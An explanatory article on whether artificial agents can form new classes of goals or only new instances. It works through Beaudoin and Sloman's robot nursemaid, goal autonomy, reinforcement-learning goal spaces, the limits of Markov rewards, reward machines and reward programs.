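# Can an artificial agent acquire new classes of goals, or only new instances of the goals its built-in generators can express?

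## Goal generators, goal descriptors and the difference between a new instance and a new class

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. The simplest agents get every goal from a person, such as winning a game or finding the shortest route. Others produce goals while they run. For example, a cleaning robot that detects a low battery forms the goal of reaching its charger, but it does so by following a rule that a person wrote. Many such agents use templates. The designer supplies a pattern with gaps, and the agent fills the gaps from perception, memory or a random draw.

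An agent that generates goals from built-in templates can form goals it never had before, but it is much less clear whether it can form goals of a kind its templates do not provide for. The answer matters for predicting what an agent might pursue after long experience. It also bears on an old dispute about people, because concept nativists hold that humans cannot learn their basic concepts. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which has several meanings that are easiest to distinguish in an agent simple enough to examine part by part.

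### The robot nursemaid

*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) sets out the design of an artificial nursemaid that looks after robot babies. Luc Beaudoin was then a doctoral student of Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham. The design developed into NML1, the agent in Beaudoin's 1994 thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*.

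The nursery consists of several play areas surrounded by ditches. The babies wander about and can fall into a ditch, run out of battery, fall ill or, if too many of them share an area, start hitting one another. The nursemaid is an immobile machine outside the nursery. It depends on simple robot nannies, which report trouble and carry out orders, and it has too little processing capacity to deal with every report. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) says that the 1994 version has a movable "eye" and senses only the room the eye is in, so its information about the other rooms goes out of date.

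Suppose baby 7 rolls towards a ditch. A nanny in the same area detects that the baby is within a set distance of the ditch and sends a signal containing an intensity, the nanny's name, and the description `closetoditch(Baby, Position, Distance)` with the three values filled in. The intensity rises as the baby gets closer to the ditch. The nursemaid can respond by producing the goal that baby 7 be back at a safe distance.

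The intensity determines the goal's insistence, a quick, rough measure of importance and urgency that is used only to decide whether the goal gets any attention. A filter compares the insistence with a threshold, which rises when the nursemaid is busy with something urgent and important. A goal below the threshold gets no attention for now, though the nursemaid may well send the signal again.

Once the goal has passed the filter, which happens quickly, the nursemaid has to assess how much it matters, how soon it will be too late to act, whether it is easy to achieve now, and how many nannies and how much planning time it will need. It also has to decide in what order to think about its pending goals, which Beaudoin and Sloman call deliberation scheduling. It then makes a plan, which is short for baby 7 because a nanny only has to pick the baby up and carry it to the middle of the area. If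 the baby wanders back in the meantime, the nursemaid can drop the plan. If another baby turns up at the edge of a ditch, the signal may be intense enough to interrupt the planning without any assessment.

The paper's scenario shows how untidy this gets. The nursemaid is considering a baby with a low battery when it infers that an older baby has vanished from view. It breaks off, asks every nanny for a view of its area, and programs itself to send out a searcher if the older baby is still missing a little later. Then it goes back to the low battery. Meanwhile, a third baby's charge is running low and gets no attention.

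A *goal descriptor* is the internal representation of what would count as achieving a goal, such as "baby 7 is at a safe distance from the ditch". (Beaudoin and Sloman use "descriptor" for the description of the problem, whereas a goal descriptor gives the condition under which the problem is over.) A *goal generator* is a mechanism that produces goal descriptors from perception, memory or chance. In the example, it is the nanny's distance check together with the nursemaid's response to the signal.

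Goal descriptors are expressed in a *goal language*, which consists of primitives and rules for combining them. A *primitive* is an element that the language does not define from its other elements. The nursemaid's primitives are predicates such as being close to a ditch or low on charge, and its one evident rule is to fill the gaps in a template with names and numbers. Filling in a template produces a *goal instance*. A *goal class* is the set of goals that share a template or a set of primitives, and it is always relative to a particular goal language.

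A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, which Beaudoin and Sloman call "non-derivative". For example, the nursemaid's care of each baby is a final goal, but when it has one baby moved out of the area with the recharge point so that another can come in, making room is a means.

### Fifty goals, fifty-five goals, five classes

The 1991 paper lists eleven kinds of motive signal. Nannies send eight of them: a baby is violent, a robot is low on charge, a baby is old enough to leave, a robot is dead, a baby is injured, a baby is near a ditch, an action has failed, and an action has succeeded. The nursemaid infers two more, that an area is overcrowded and that a baby is missing. An administrator sends the last, announcing babies about to arrive.

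Five of these goals that concern a single baby can each be treated as a template with one gap, for the baby's name: charged, clear of the ditch, treated for injuries, kept apart while violent, found when missing. With ten babies there are 5 × 10 = 50 possible instances. When an eleventh baby arrives, there are 55. The nursemaid can now have five goals that it could not have had before, but it still has five classes of goal. In general, *k* templates and *n* babies give *kn* instances, and *n* can keep growing while *k* stays the same. Adding gaps for places or charge levels would make the number of instances grow faster without changing the number of classes.

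No template covers the goal that the babies should stand in a symmetrical pattern, and the nursemaid has no descriptor for it. None of its predicates describes the shape of an arrangement, and it has no rule for building such a predicate out of positions. It already has the perception and action that the goal would need. The nannies report the position and identity of the babies they see, and the nursemaid keeps these in its model of the nursery. The commands that take a baby to the infirmary could also take it to its place in a pattern.

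A slightly richer goal language would change that. If the nursemaid's language included coordinates, addition and subtraction, and the phrase "for every", it could define symmetry about a vertical line at *c*: for every baby at (*c* + *d*, *y*) there is a baby at (*c* − *d*, *y*). Symmetry would then be available from the start, even if the agent ran for years without producing it. Since one language can express a goal that another can't, the claim that an agent has acquired a new class of goals means very little until somebody says which language the agent had to begin with.

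The *expressible range* is every goal descriptor the goal language allows, whether or not the agent ever produces it. The *reachable range* is the part of the expressible range that the agent's generators are likely to produce in its lifetime. The two ranges differ even for the plain nursemaid. If a baby strays into a section that no nanny is watching, "clear of the ditch" is a well-formed goal for that baby, but no nanny is there to send the signal that would produce it.

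Beaudoin and Sloman considered richer expressions for orders, but not for goals. They suggested that a nursemaid might obey `take(nearest(baby, (A2, 50, 0)), A1)`, for which it must first work out which baby the inner expression picks out, and they wondered about orders to thin out one area into another. Nesting expressions this way is the beginning of a real rule of combination. Among the motive signals, only the reports that an action failed or succeeded have a slot that could hold a whole command. The nested orders were meant to spare the nursemaid some small decisions, and the paper does not use them to widen the nursemaid's range of goals.

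### Four things that "new goal" can mean

The simplest kind of new goal is a new instance, such as the goal that baby 11 be clear of the ditch, which only fills a gap in an existing goal descriptor with a new name. Final goals can be new in this way too. Beaudoin and Sloman count the disposition to look after each baby as a separate motivator, from which non-derivative goals arise, and they conclude that many babies mean many motivators. By that count, the eleventh baby gives the nursemaid a new source of final goals. An agent could keep gaining final goals this way without ever gaining a new class, so a new final goal is weak evidence of a new class.

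A goal can also be a new combination of old primitives. "Baby 4 is charged before baby 5 leaves the infirmary" combines familiar conditions, but the agent needs a rule for "before" to express it. With such a rule, it can build templates that its designer never wrote down. These are new classes if goals are sorted by template, but not if they are sorted by primitives. Either way, the range of goals the agent can express stays the same, because the rule already allowed these combinations.

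Adding a new primitive is a larger change. Suppose some babies do badly when they are lonely, and no combination of the agent's existing primitives, such as position, charge, age and injuries, picks out the lonely ones. An agent that came to represent loneliness would gain a primitive that it could not have defined before, and its expressible range would grow. *Generator extension* is learning that expands the expressible range by adding primitives, rules or generators.

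In the remaining possibility, the language does not change. In the scenario, the nursemaid has a baby moved out of area 4 because another baby needs the recharge point there and the area would otherwise be too full. "Area 4 has room" is a means. Suppose the nursemaid kept area 4 half empty even when no baby needed charging and nothing else depended on it. The descriptor would be the same, but the nursemaid would have a new final goal because it would be keeping the space free for its own sake.

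Nobody disputes that agents with goal templates can acquire new instances of goals. The arguments are about whether they can acquire new primitives and new final goals, and answering one question does not answer the other. An agent might learn to detect loneliness without acquiring any goal to relieve it. It is also possible that an agent never learns a new predicate but comes to pursue for its own sake something it first pursued only as a means to another goal.

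An agent can acquire a new goal generator without acquiring a new class of goals. Beaudoin and Sloman suggest that the nursemaid could set up temporary generators to bring back a postponed goal when conditions suited it. The delayed search for the missing baby works in much the same way. Such a generator is new, but every goal it can produce was already expressible. Sloman's more ambitious idea is that generators could produce other generators, but these too might be limited to generators that were already expressible.

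### Describing a goal and coming to want it

The nursemaid can represent states that it never tries to bring about. Each baby has a maximum speed, which a nanny can report on request, and the nursemaid even prefers faster babies, other things being equal. It could represent baby 3 with a higher maximum speed without any new concept, but no generator makes that state a goal. Wanting something, in a machine of this kind, requires at least that some mechanism generates a descriptor of it as a goal and that the descriptor then competes with others for attention and action. For a final goal, the mechanism must generate the descriptor without deriving it from another goal.

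Beaudoin (2026), in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, an essay that looks back on the thesis, separates the mechanisms that generate motivators (which include goals, norms, preferences and commitments) from those that evaluate them. An agent may generate a motivator and not adopt it, in which case it is a wish, or adopt it and never act on it. The symmetrical nursery could therefore fail to become a working goal at several points. The agent may have no way to describe it, or may have a description but no generator that uses it. The filter may block the goal whenever it comes up, or assessment may reject it every time because some battery always needs attention. Learning that removes one of these obstacles leaves the others in place.

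In the nursemaid's specification, learning comes in at the assessment stage. The nursemaid uses rules of thumb to judge importance, urgency and cost, and Beaudoin and Sloman remark that a more sophisticated model would learn these rules. A nursemaid that learned to deal with ditches before batteries might save more babies, but the range of goals it could express would stay the same.

The nursemaid has a closed list of templates because its designers wanted a simple first model, so the list is not evidence that machines or people must have one. The Birmingham group was working on another problem, how an agent copes with many unrelated motives at once. Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright (1994), in *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes*, describe their architectures as "broad and shallow", meaning that they combine many capabilities and develop most of them in little depth. Wright,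 Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, apply an architecture from the same research to human grief. They state that they do not claim it is part of the causal structure of the human mind, and they call it an early stage in a search.

Beaudoin now makes a broader claim about people. The 2026 essay says that "productive practice", meaning deliberate activity aimed at useful and fairly lasting changes in a person's knowledge, skills, habits and motivation, may build "new monitors and motivators". This is a claim about acquiring motives through learning, but "new" could mean a new class of goal or only a new instance of an existing class. For example, someone who practises the violin for years may come to care about intonation in a way that no beginner does. The example alone doesn't show whether this is a new class of goal or an old concern with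 doing things well, now applied to intonation.

### What early writers on autonomy required

Other researchers in the 1990s asked what an agent must do before its goals count as its own. Norman, who worked on the problem with Derek Long at University College London, argues that a fixed list of goals fails when the world changes unpredictably, because a goal may become pointless or impossible, or may need achieving again. Norman calls the remedy goal autonomy. A goal-autonomous agent generates goals in response to changes in its environment, to serve many motives. In Norman's test case, a standing motive to keep a simulated warehouse fully stocked produces particular goals as conditions change. Such an agent will have an unpredictable and "potentially unlimited" number of goals, so most of Norman's thesis is about rationing attention among them.

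An agent can generate an unlimited number of goals that all belong to one class. For example, a single motive to keep the warehouse stocked can produce endless goals, all of them about stocking. The definition of goal autonomy does not require an agent to generate new classes of goals.

Norman considers the ability to generate goals necessary for autonomy but does not claim that it is sufficient. According to Norman, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) took it to be both necessary and sufficient in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*. They treat autonomous agents as a special case of agents, and agents as a special case of objects. A later paper, *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, keeps the idea and calls the ability to generate one's own goals an absolute notion of autonomy, in contrast to autonomy that comes in degrees. The paper ties that ability closely to motivation,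 which raises the question of where the motivations come from.

In *Why does an Agent Act*, Morignot and Hayes-Roth say that the designer can preset an agent's motivational profile or the agent can change it itself. If the profile only sets the strength of motivations the agent already has, changing it doesn't give the agent new classes of goals. It alters which goals are likely to come up, and so the reachable range, but adds nothing to the expressible range.

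The practical worry behind this work persists in Addison's *La VIDA*, which considers agents that run long enough in uncertain surroundings to meet situations nobody designed them for, where their old goals no longer apply and they have little guidance in choosing others. Addison wants the new goals to be broadly useful, draw on skills the agent already has, and fit social norms. An agent could sometimes meet those requirements by filling an old template in a new way, but where no template fits the situation, it would need a new class of goal.

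Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, argue that a system can be autonomous without acquiring new goals. A system that chooses between watching television at home and going to the movies chooses autonomously, even if it had both goals all along. In their view, autonomy depends on having several top-level goals, none of them a subgoal of another, and being able to select among them. They point out that the Unix operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a process, yet few people would call it autonomous. Nor do they think that generating goals at random within a preset domain makes a system autonomous.

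They also doubt that truly new goals are possible. Following the AI pioneer Allen Newell, they define a goal as a pair: the system's current state and a set of final states that does not include it. Both come from a fixed set *S* of possible states, and two goals are equivalent if their final states are the same. If *S* has *N* members, the number of non-equivalent goals that could be achieved is 2^*N* − 2, which leaves out the empty set and the whole of *S*. Ten states allow 1,022 goals. On this definition, every goal already exists as a set once *S* is fixed. But a set of states is not yet a goal descriptor. For example, the symmetrical arrangements of babies form a set of nursery states that the nursemaid has no means of representing.

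Covrigaru and Lindsay give a different argument. They say a system gets a new goal either by taking it over from an outside agent or by constructing it as a subgoal, so its initial structure determines "in one way or another" every goal it ever has. The rescue of baby 7 fits neither route very well, since nobody gives the nursemaid that goal and Beaudoin and Sloman count such goals as non-derivative. But it does fit what Covrigaru and Lindsay call standing goals. A standing goal, such as always having clean dishes in the cupboard, serves as a template, creating an instance of an ordinary goal each time the dishes run out.

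The word "determines" raises a larger difficulty. A deterministic agent might start without any concept of loneliness, learn one from its experience with babies, and begin to act on it. Its initial structure and experience would determine that goal, just as the nursemaid's programming determines the rescue of baby 7. An agent that only fills in templates and one that extends its language can both be deterministic, so determinism doesn't distinguish them.

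## What a fixed goal language can and cannot express

The nursemaid's designers wrote its goal generators as explicit rules. Many newer agents that set their own goals use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In most of these systems an engineer still fixes the goal language in advance, although the agent looks much freer than the nursemaid because it can practise an enormous variety of goals that no person picked for it. Knowing the goal language, we can work out quite precisely what the agent can aim at.

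### Practising goals from a predefined space

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. With one reward function, the agent has, in effect, one goal. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a code for the current goal as an extra input, so one policy can serve many goals.

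In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define an autotelic agent's goal as a compact code, or embedding, paired with a goal-achievement function that measures progress. This pair is the agent's goal descriptor, and the rule that samples a code is its goal generator.

Suppose a robot arm can push a block around a table, and its goals are target positions for the block. The agent observes where the block is, samples a target 30 centimetres to the left, and runs its policy with that target as input. When the attempt ends, the goal-achievement function returns 1 if the block is within a centimetre of the target and 0 if it isn't. The agent stores the attempt and adjusts its policy to make a score of 1 more likely. It can also learn from a miss. If the block ended 10 centimetres to the right, the agent can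 relabel the attempt as a success at the goal "10 centimetres to the right". Researchers call this hindsight learning, and it allows the agent to learn about several goals from one attempt.

Colas and colleagues sort goals into four kinds, and an engineer can predefine any of them:

| Kind of goal | What the code contains | How the agent scores itself |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a list | Which objective is current, such as reaching a guitar or reaching a key | That objective's own reward function |
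| Target features | Values to reach, such as a block's coordinates or a whole image | Distance from the target, or 1 once the distance is small enough |
| A yes-or-no condition | A constraint in predicates or words, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer" | 1 if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| A balance of objectives | A weight for each objective | The weighted sum of the objectives' rewards |

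One of the larger predefined goal spaces in the survey is that of XLand, a family of simulated multiplayer worlds. Its goals are logical formulas built from predicates such as being near, being on, seeing and holding, which apply to objects, players and floors. An agent could aim to hold one object while standing near another player and out of sight of a third thing, even if nobody had thought of that combination. But if no predicate describes weight, no formula can specify the heavy objects. The survey counts XLand among the systems that sample goals only from "a pre-defined bounded space".

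The survey still classes XLand's agents as *autotelic*, its word for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. In the simplest autotelic agents, the engineer supplies the goal space and the scoring, and the agent only chooses goals from that space. Like Norman's term "goal autonomy", "autotelic" means that the agent picks its own goals, but it doesn't specify where the goal language came from.

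### The closure argument

Let *P* be an agent's primitives and *R* its rules of combination. The *closure* of *P* under *R* is the smallest set that contains every member of *P* and everything the rules in *R* produce from members of the set. In XLand, *P* includes conditions such as "holding the yellow sphere", and *R* includes "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose that every goal descriptor the agent ever has is either a primitive or the output of a rule applied to descriptors it already has. The primitives are, by definition, in the closure of the primitives under the rules. If a rule's inputs are in the closure, its output is too. By induction on the number of steps, every descriptor the agent ever has is in the closure. Sampling selects members of this set, and practice changes the policy for achieving them, but neither adds a primitive or a rule. The closure is therefore the agent's expressible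 range, and it does not change over the agent's lifetime.

This is close to a truth of logic, but it applies only to an agent whose learning adds no predicates to *P* and no rules to *R*. Even for such an agent, one rule that nests descriptors inside each other is enough to make the range of goals infinite.

A reduced version of the nursery gives a sense of the sizes involved. Put three babies in four places: areas 1, 2 and 3, and the infirmary. There are 3 × 4 = 12 simple goals, such as "baby 1 is in area 2". Each baby can be in any of the four places, so there are 4³ = 64 configurations. By joining three simple goals with "and", the agent can single out any one configuration, and by joining configurations with "or" it can describe any set of them. That gives 2^64 goals, or about 18 billion billion, if we include the goal that nothing satisfies and the goal that everything satisfies. (Covrigaru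 and Lindsay's formula leaves those two out.)

An agent that tried one of these goals every second would need about 585 billion years to try them all. In ten years it would try about one in 58 billion. All of these goals are expressible, but only a tiny fraction are reachable, and which ones depends on the goal generator.

Much of the work that Colas and colleagues review concerns how to choose which expressible goals an agent pursues. Some generators favour goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent achieves sometimes but not always. This works badly when success is partly luck, since an agent that tries to make a coin land heads will keep succeeding half the time and learn nothing. Other generators therefore estimate how fast the agent's success rate is changing in each region of the goal space and sample more where it is changing quickly. Others favour regions the agent has rarely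 tried. Many agents sample only goals that resemble states they have already encountered, which, according to the survey, "drastically limits exploration". For these agents, a goal can be expressible and still have no chance of being sampled. Better selection can fix that and may greatly change what an agent does over its lifetime, but it doesn't change the range of goals the agent can express.

### Goals that depend on history

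None of the 2^64 goals expresses "baby 1 has visited the infirmary at least once". Consider two histories, one in which baby 1 goes to the infirmary and returns to area 1, and another in which baby 1 never leaves area 1. The other two babies stay put in both, so both histories end in the same configuration. Any goal that is a set of configurations is therefore achieved in both histories or in neither, but the goal of having visited the infirmary is achieved only in the first.

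One extra bit of memory fixes this. The bit starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when baby 1 enters the infirmary. The 64 configurations and the bit make 128 combinations, but 16 can't occur because the bit can't be 0 while baby 1 is in the infirmary. The remaining 112 states give 2^112 definable goals, including the missing one. The agent needs no new sensor, since it could already detect a baby in the infirmary. But "has visited" is a new primitive relative to the twelve simple goals, because no combination of present positions defines it.

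Goals of this sort are common. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. Yet Colas and colleagues report that every reinforcement-learning approach in their survey used goals whose completion the agent could judge from a single state. An engineer can work around this limit by adding a feature to the state, such as the difference between the current state and the starting one, but each feature covers only the goals the engineer had in mind.

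### What a single reward can express

Reinforcement learning rests on an idea that the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. The simplest kind of reward is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action, and perhaps the next state. If Markov rewards could express every goal, a fixed goal language would hardly be a restriction.

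Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and presses a left or a right button in each. Its goal is to press the same button both times, so LL and RR are good and LR and RL are bad. Let *a*(L) and *a*(R) be the rewards for the two buttons in the first room, and *b*(L) and *b*(R) the rewards in the second. Because the reward depends only on the current step, *b* cannot depend on what the agent pressed earlier. The total values are then:

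V(LL) = *a*(L) + *b*(L)

V(RR) = *a*(R) + *b*(R)

V(LR) = *a*(L) + *b*(R)

V(RL) = *a*(R) + *b*(L)

Adding the lines in pairs gives V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL), since both sides contain the same four rewards. But if LL and RR were each better than both LR and RL, the left side would be larger. So no choice of rewards makes exactly LL and RR best, and if those two tie for the top, all four tie. Giving later rewards less weight, as reinforcement learning usually does, only rescales *b*.

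In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider the mirror image of this case, in which the agent has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states. They prove that no change to the discount, or to how actions move the agent between the states, makes the task expressible. Another of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. Their theorem covers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, there are some environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

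They also give an efficient test for whether a reward exists. It turns the requirements into linear inequalities and either finds a reward that satisfies them or shows that there isn't one. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact shares have little bearing on the tasks people actually set, because the environments were tiny and the tasks were drawn at random, but the failures are evidently not confined to contrived puzzles.

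As with the infirmary, memory removes the obstacle. If the state in the second room records which button the agent pressed in the first, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a matching press and 0 otherwise. LL and RR are then worth 1, and LR and RL are worth 0. The derivation fails because *b* now depends on the earlier press. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 result as a limit on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space as the environment. In its analysis, preferences can depend on the whole history, and a reward represents them if and only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory plus a further axiom about time.

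A designer can also use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a list of Markov rewards that characterises it. In the two-room example, the first reward could give +1 for pressing left in the first room and −1 for pressing left in the second. LL and RR would then both total 0, LR would total 1, and RL would total −1. A second reward could reverse all the signs. If both totals must be at least 0, only LL and RR pass.

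### Fairness, caution and the ability to go back

How much a single reward can express depends on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is defined as one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. They prefer a stricter standard, that the reward must rank all policies correctly. An agent in a complex environment will probably never find the best policy, so the reward should also rank decent policies above terrible ones. By that standard, they find that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three familiar kinds.

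One kind involves several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only if the trade-off between them is a fixed weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out giving one objective absolute priority over another or maximising whichever is doing worst. For example, suppose two babies need charging, the nursemaid has two turns to give, and the state does not record who has had one. Fairness favours one turn each, so LR and RL should beat LL and RR, which is again impossible under the two-room equation.

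Risk causes a similar problem. A cautious agent might prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model caution by applying a curve, such as a square root, to the total. But Skalse and Abate prove that, under standard discounting, no other Markov reward can reproduce the curved total across all possible trajectories. The only changes to the total that a Markov reward can reproduce are rescaling it and adding a constant. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account unless the state includes it.

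The last kind of goal concerns what the agent could do. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back open, but not to take it. In any one known environment, an engineer can list the states that have no way back and penalise them. No single Markov reward does this in every environment, because the list depends on how the environment works. To express this goal, a goal language needs a primitive for what is possible, in addition to its primitives for what happens.

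### Richer languages

A *reward machine* supplies memory systematically. It has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and outputs rewards as it moves. For the infirmary goal it needs two states, "not yet" and "visited". According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine keeps enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. The agent learns over pairs (*s*, *ω*), where *s* is the environment's state and *ω* is the machine's, as *LANTERN* (2026) describes in detail. Standard learning methods then work without modification, because the pair contains everything about the past that affects the reward.

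*Linear temporal logic* instead adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not", so a designer can write "eventually, baby 1 is in the infirmary" as a formula. It can also describe behaviour that never ends. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses the same pairing of environment and machine for goals about infinite sequences, such as returning to a charging point infinitely often.

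Whether reward machines are less expressive than temporal logic depends on what is compared. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) compares the sequences of events each language can describe, and places reward machines below temporal logic because they cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rankings of policies each language can produce, and prove that each can express something the other cannot. A formula of temporal logic is either true or false of a given history, so in a deterministic environment it can sort policies into successes and failures, but it cannot rank three of them as good, better and best, which ordinary rewards do easily.

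Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and determine, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express everything the second can. In many cases, each can express objectives that the other cannot. Some very general formalisms are at the top of the resulting ordering, but the researchers suspect that none of them is tractable to optimise in general. An agent that switched languages could therefore become able to express some goals and lose the ability to express others, so calling the change simply an extension would be misleading.

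Reward machines cannot express goals that require unbounded counting. Suppose an agent should deliver exactly as many parcels as it has collected, however many that is. A machine with *m* internal states cannot distinguish all *m* + 1 counts from 0 to *m*, so at least two of them, say 3 and 8, must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same reward for delivering three parcels in both cases, though this meets the goal only when the agent has collected three. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) addresses this limit by connecting reward machines to a specification language that can count and handle conditions with parameters.

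*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead, a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recent item. In its example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and retrace its path to the exit. The machine stacks each move on the way in and removes it when the agent makes the opposite move on the way out. A machine with two or more counters is more powerful still, because it can compute anything a general-purpose computer can.

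Using a stack can make the learning problem much larger. With four possible moves, a stack of up to ten items has 1,398,101 possible contents, and an agent that conditions its behaviour on the whole stack may have to learn what to do for each of them. In the maze it doesn't need to, because the top item alone determines the next step back. An agent that sees only the top item has five cases to learn, one for each move and one for an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a condition under which such an agent can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. Two agents with the same goal language can therefore differ greatly in which of its goals they can learn to achieve.

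All these languages make *R* richer but leave *P* unchanged. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes both reward machines and temporal logics as starting from a predefined set of atomic propositions. In one of its examples, the agent has to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. The sequence can be arbitrarily elaborate, but its steps can refer only to colours and shapes. Similarly, a nursemaid with perfect memory could aim to relieve lonely babies only if some pattern in its records of position, charge, age and injuries distinguished them from other babies.

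### Reward programs

The natural end point is to write the goal-achievement function in a general-purpose programming language. Such a *reward program* takes the agent's observation history and returns a score. It can count, store a path, check an arrangement for symmetry, or take the square root of a total. Reward programs can express any goal whose achievement is computable from a finite observation history. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list them among the goal languages that can express more than Markov rewards.

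If an agent's goal language is universal, the closure argument remains valid but rules out very little. The phrase "new class of goals" also becomes ambiguous. If we sort goals by their primitives, all the agent's goals belong to one class from the outset, and writing more programs will not produce another. This is why some replies to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a basic concept also appeal to universal computation. The agent's remaining limits are mostly practical.

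The agent's sensors are the exception, because they limit what it can express even if its programming language is universal. If two situations produce exactly the same observations, every reward program gives them the same score. An agent that cannot detect loneliness, directly or through its effects, cannot write a program that tracks it. Adding a sensor that responds to loneliness would be generator extension in the full sense.

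Some goals also fall outside the range because no finite history settles them. A program can detect that baby 7 has fallen into a ditch, but it can never confirm that baby 7 will not fall in later. Other goals do so because they concern probabilities across many possible histories. Suppose the goal is to succeed at least half the time, with no preference for doing better. An agent that maximises its average score, where success scores more than failure, will still prefer an 80% chance of success to a 60% chance. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function from histories to scores avoids this. The agent would need a goal defined over its policy as a whole.

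Memory is a limit because a universal language assumes it is unlimited. A real machine with *b* bits of memory has at most 2^*b* internal states, so strictly speaking it is a very large reward machine, and the argument about parcels applies to it at some enormous count. In practice, the agent will run short of room for its own history long before it reaches that count.

Search is usually a much tighter limit than expressibility. A generator that writes programs by picking each symbol at random from a stock of 50 has about a 1 in 10^34 chance of writing a particular 20-symbol program for symmetry, so the goal is expressible but will almost certainly never come up. If the agent gains a single symbol that stands for "symmetrical", the chance of writing a particular three-symbol program that uses it is 1 in 132,651. At one attempt per second, that program is likely to appear within a couple of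 days. The new symbol is only an abbreviation, so it makes the goal easier to find without changing which goals the agent can express. A less naive generator, such as a language model trained on human code, changes the odds in a similar way.

These odds are for one particular program, and many programs can express the same goal. Abel and Ho explain this using the linguists' distinction between syntax and semantics. They suggest that "cook at home more" and "eat out less" mean nearly the same thing, but that the first may be easier to plan from because a person can start with one dish instead of listing every restaurant to avoid. Rewriting an old goal in a more convenient form may make the agent more likely to achieve it, but this only gives the agent a new descriptor for the same goal.

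Finally, the agent has to be able to learn from the program it has written. If a program returns 1 when the babies stand in a symmetrical pattern and 0 otherwise, two asymmetrical arrangements both score 0, even if one is closer to symmetry. Unless the agent produces a symmetrical pattern by chance, every attempt scores 0 and it has no signal for improving its policy. A program that counts the babies already standing opposite another would reward partial progress, but the agent would have to find that program too.

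## Learning new goal spaces, predicates and generators

The closure argument covers only agents whose learning does not change their primitives and rules. Since the 2010s, researchers have built agents that learn part of their goal language from experience, and others have proposed agents that would learn more of it. Some of these designs learn the codes in which an agent expresses its goals, and some keep adding new sets of codes. Others add predicates, or mechanisms that produce new goal generators. The designer still fixes some part of every design, and it is unclear whether that part limits the agent's possible goals in the same way that fixed primitives and rules do.

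### Goal spaces learned from images

Early agents that explored by setting their own goals needed an engineer to choose what the goals were about, such as a ball's coordinates, and to write a program that extracted those coordinates from a camera image. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) had the agent learn for itself which coordinates to use.

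Their simulated robot arm has seven joints and can move a ball once its tip touches the ball. Before moving the arm, the agent watches the ball appear at random positions in 70 × 70 pixel images that don't show the arm. It uses these images to train an *autoencoder*, a neural network with a narrow middle. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images, so the code has to preserve what distinguishes one image from another. In these images that is the ball's position, which two numbers can describe.

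The agent then starts to practise. It draws a random code as its goal, favouring regions where the codes of the observed images are dense. It searches its memory for the attempt whose resulting code was nearest to the goal, repeats that attempt's 21 motor settings with some random variation, and encodes the resulting image. Its score is the distance between this new code and the goal. The goal descriptor is therefore a short list of numbers whose meaning the agent has not been told.

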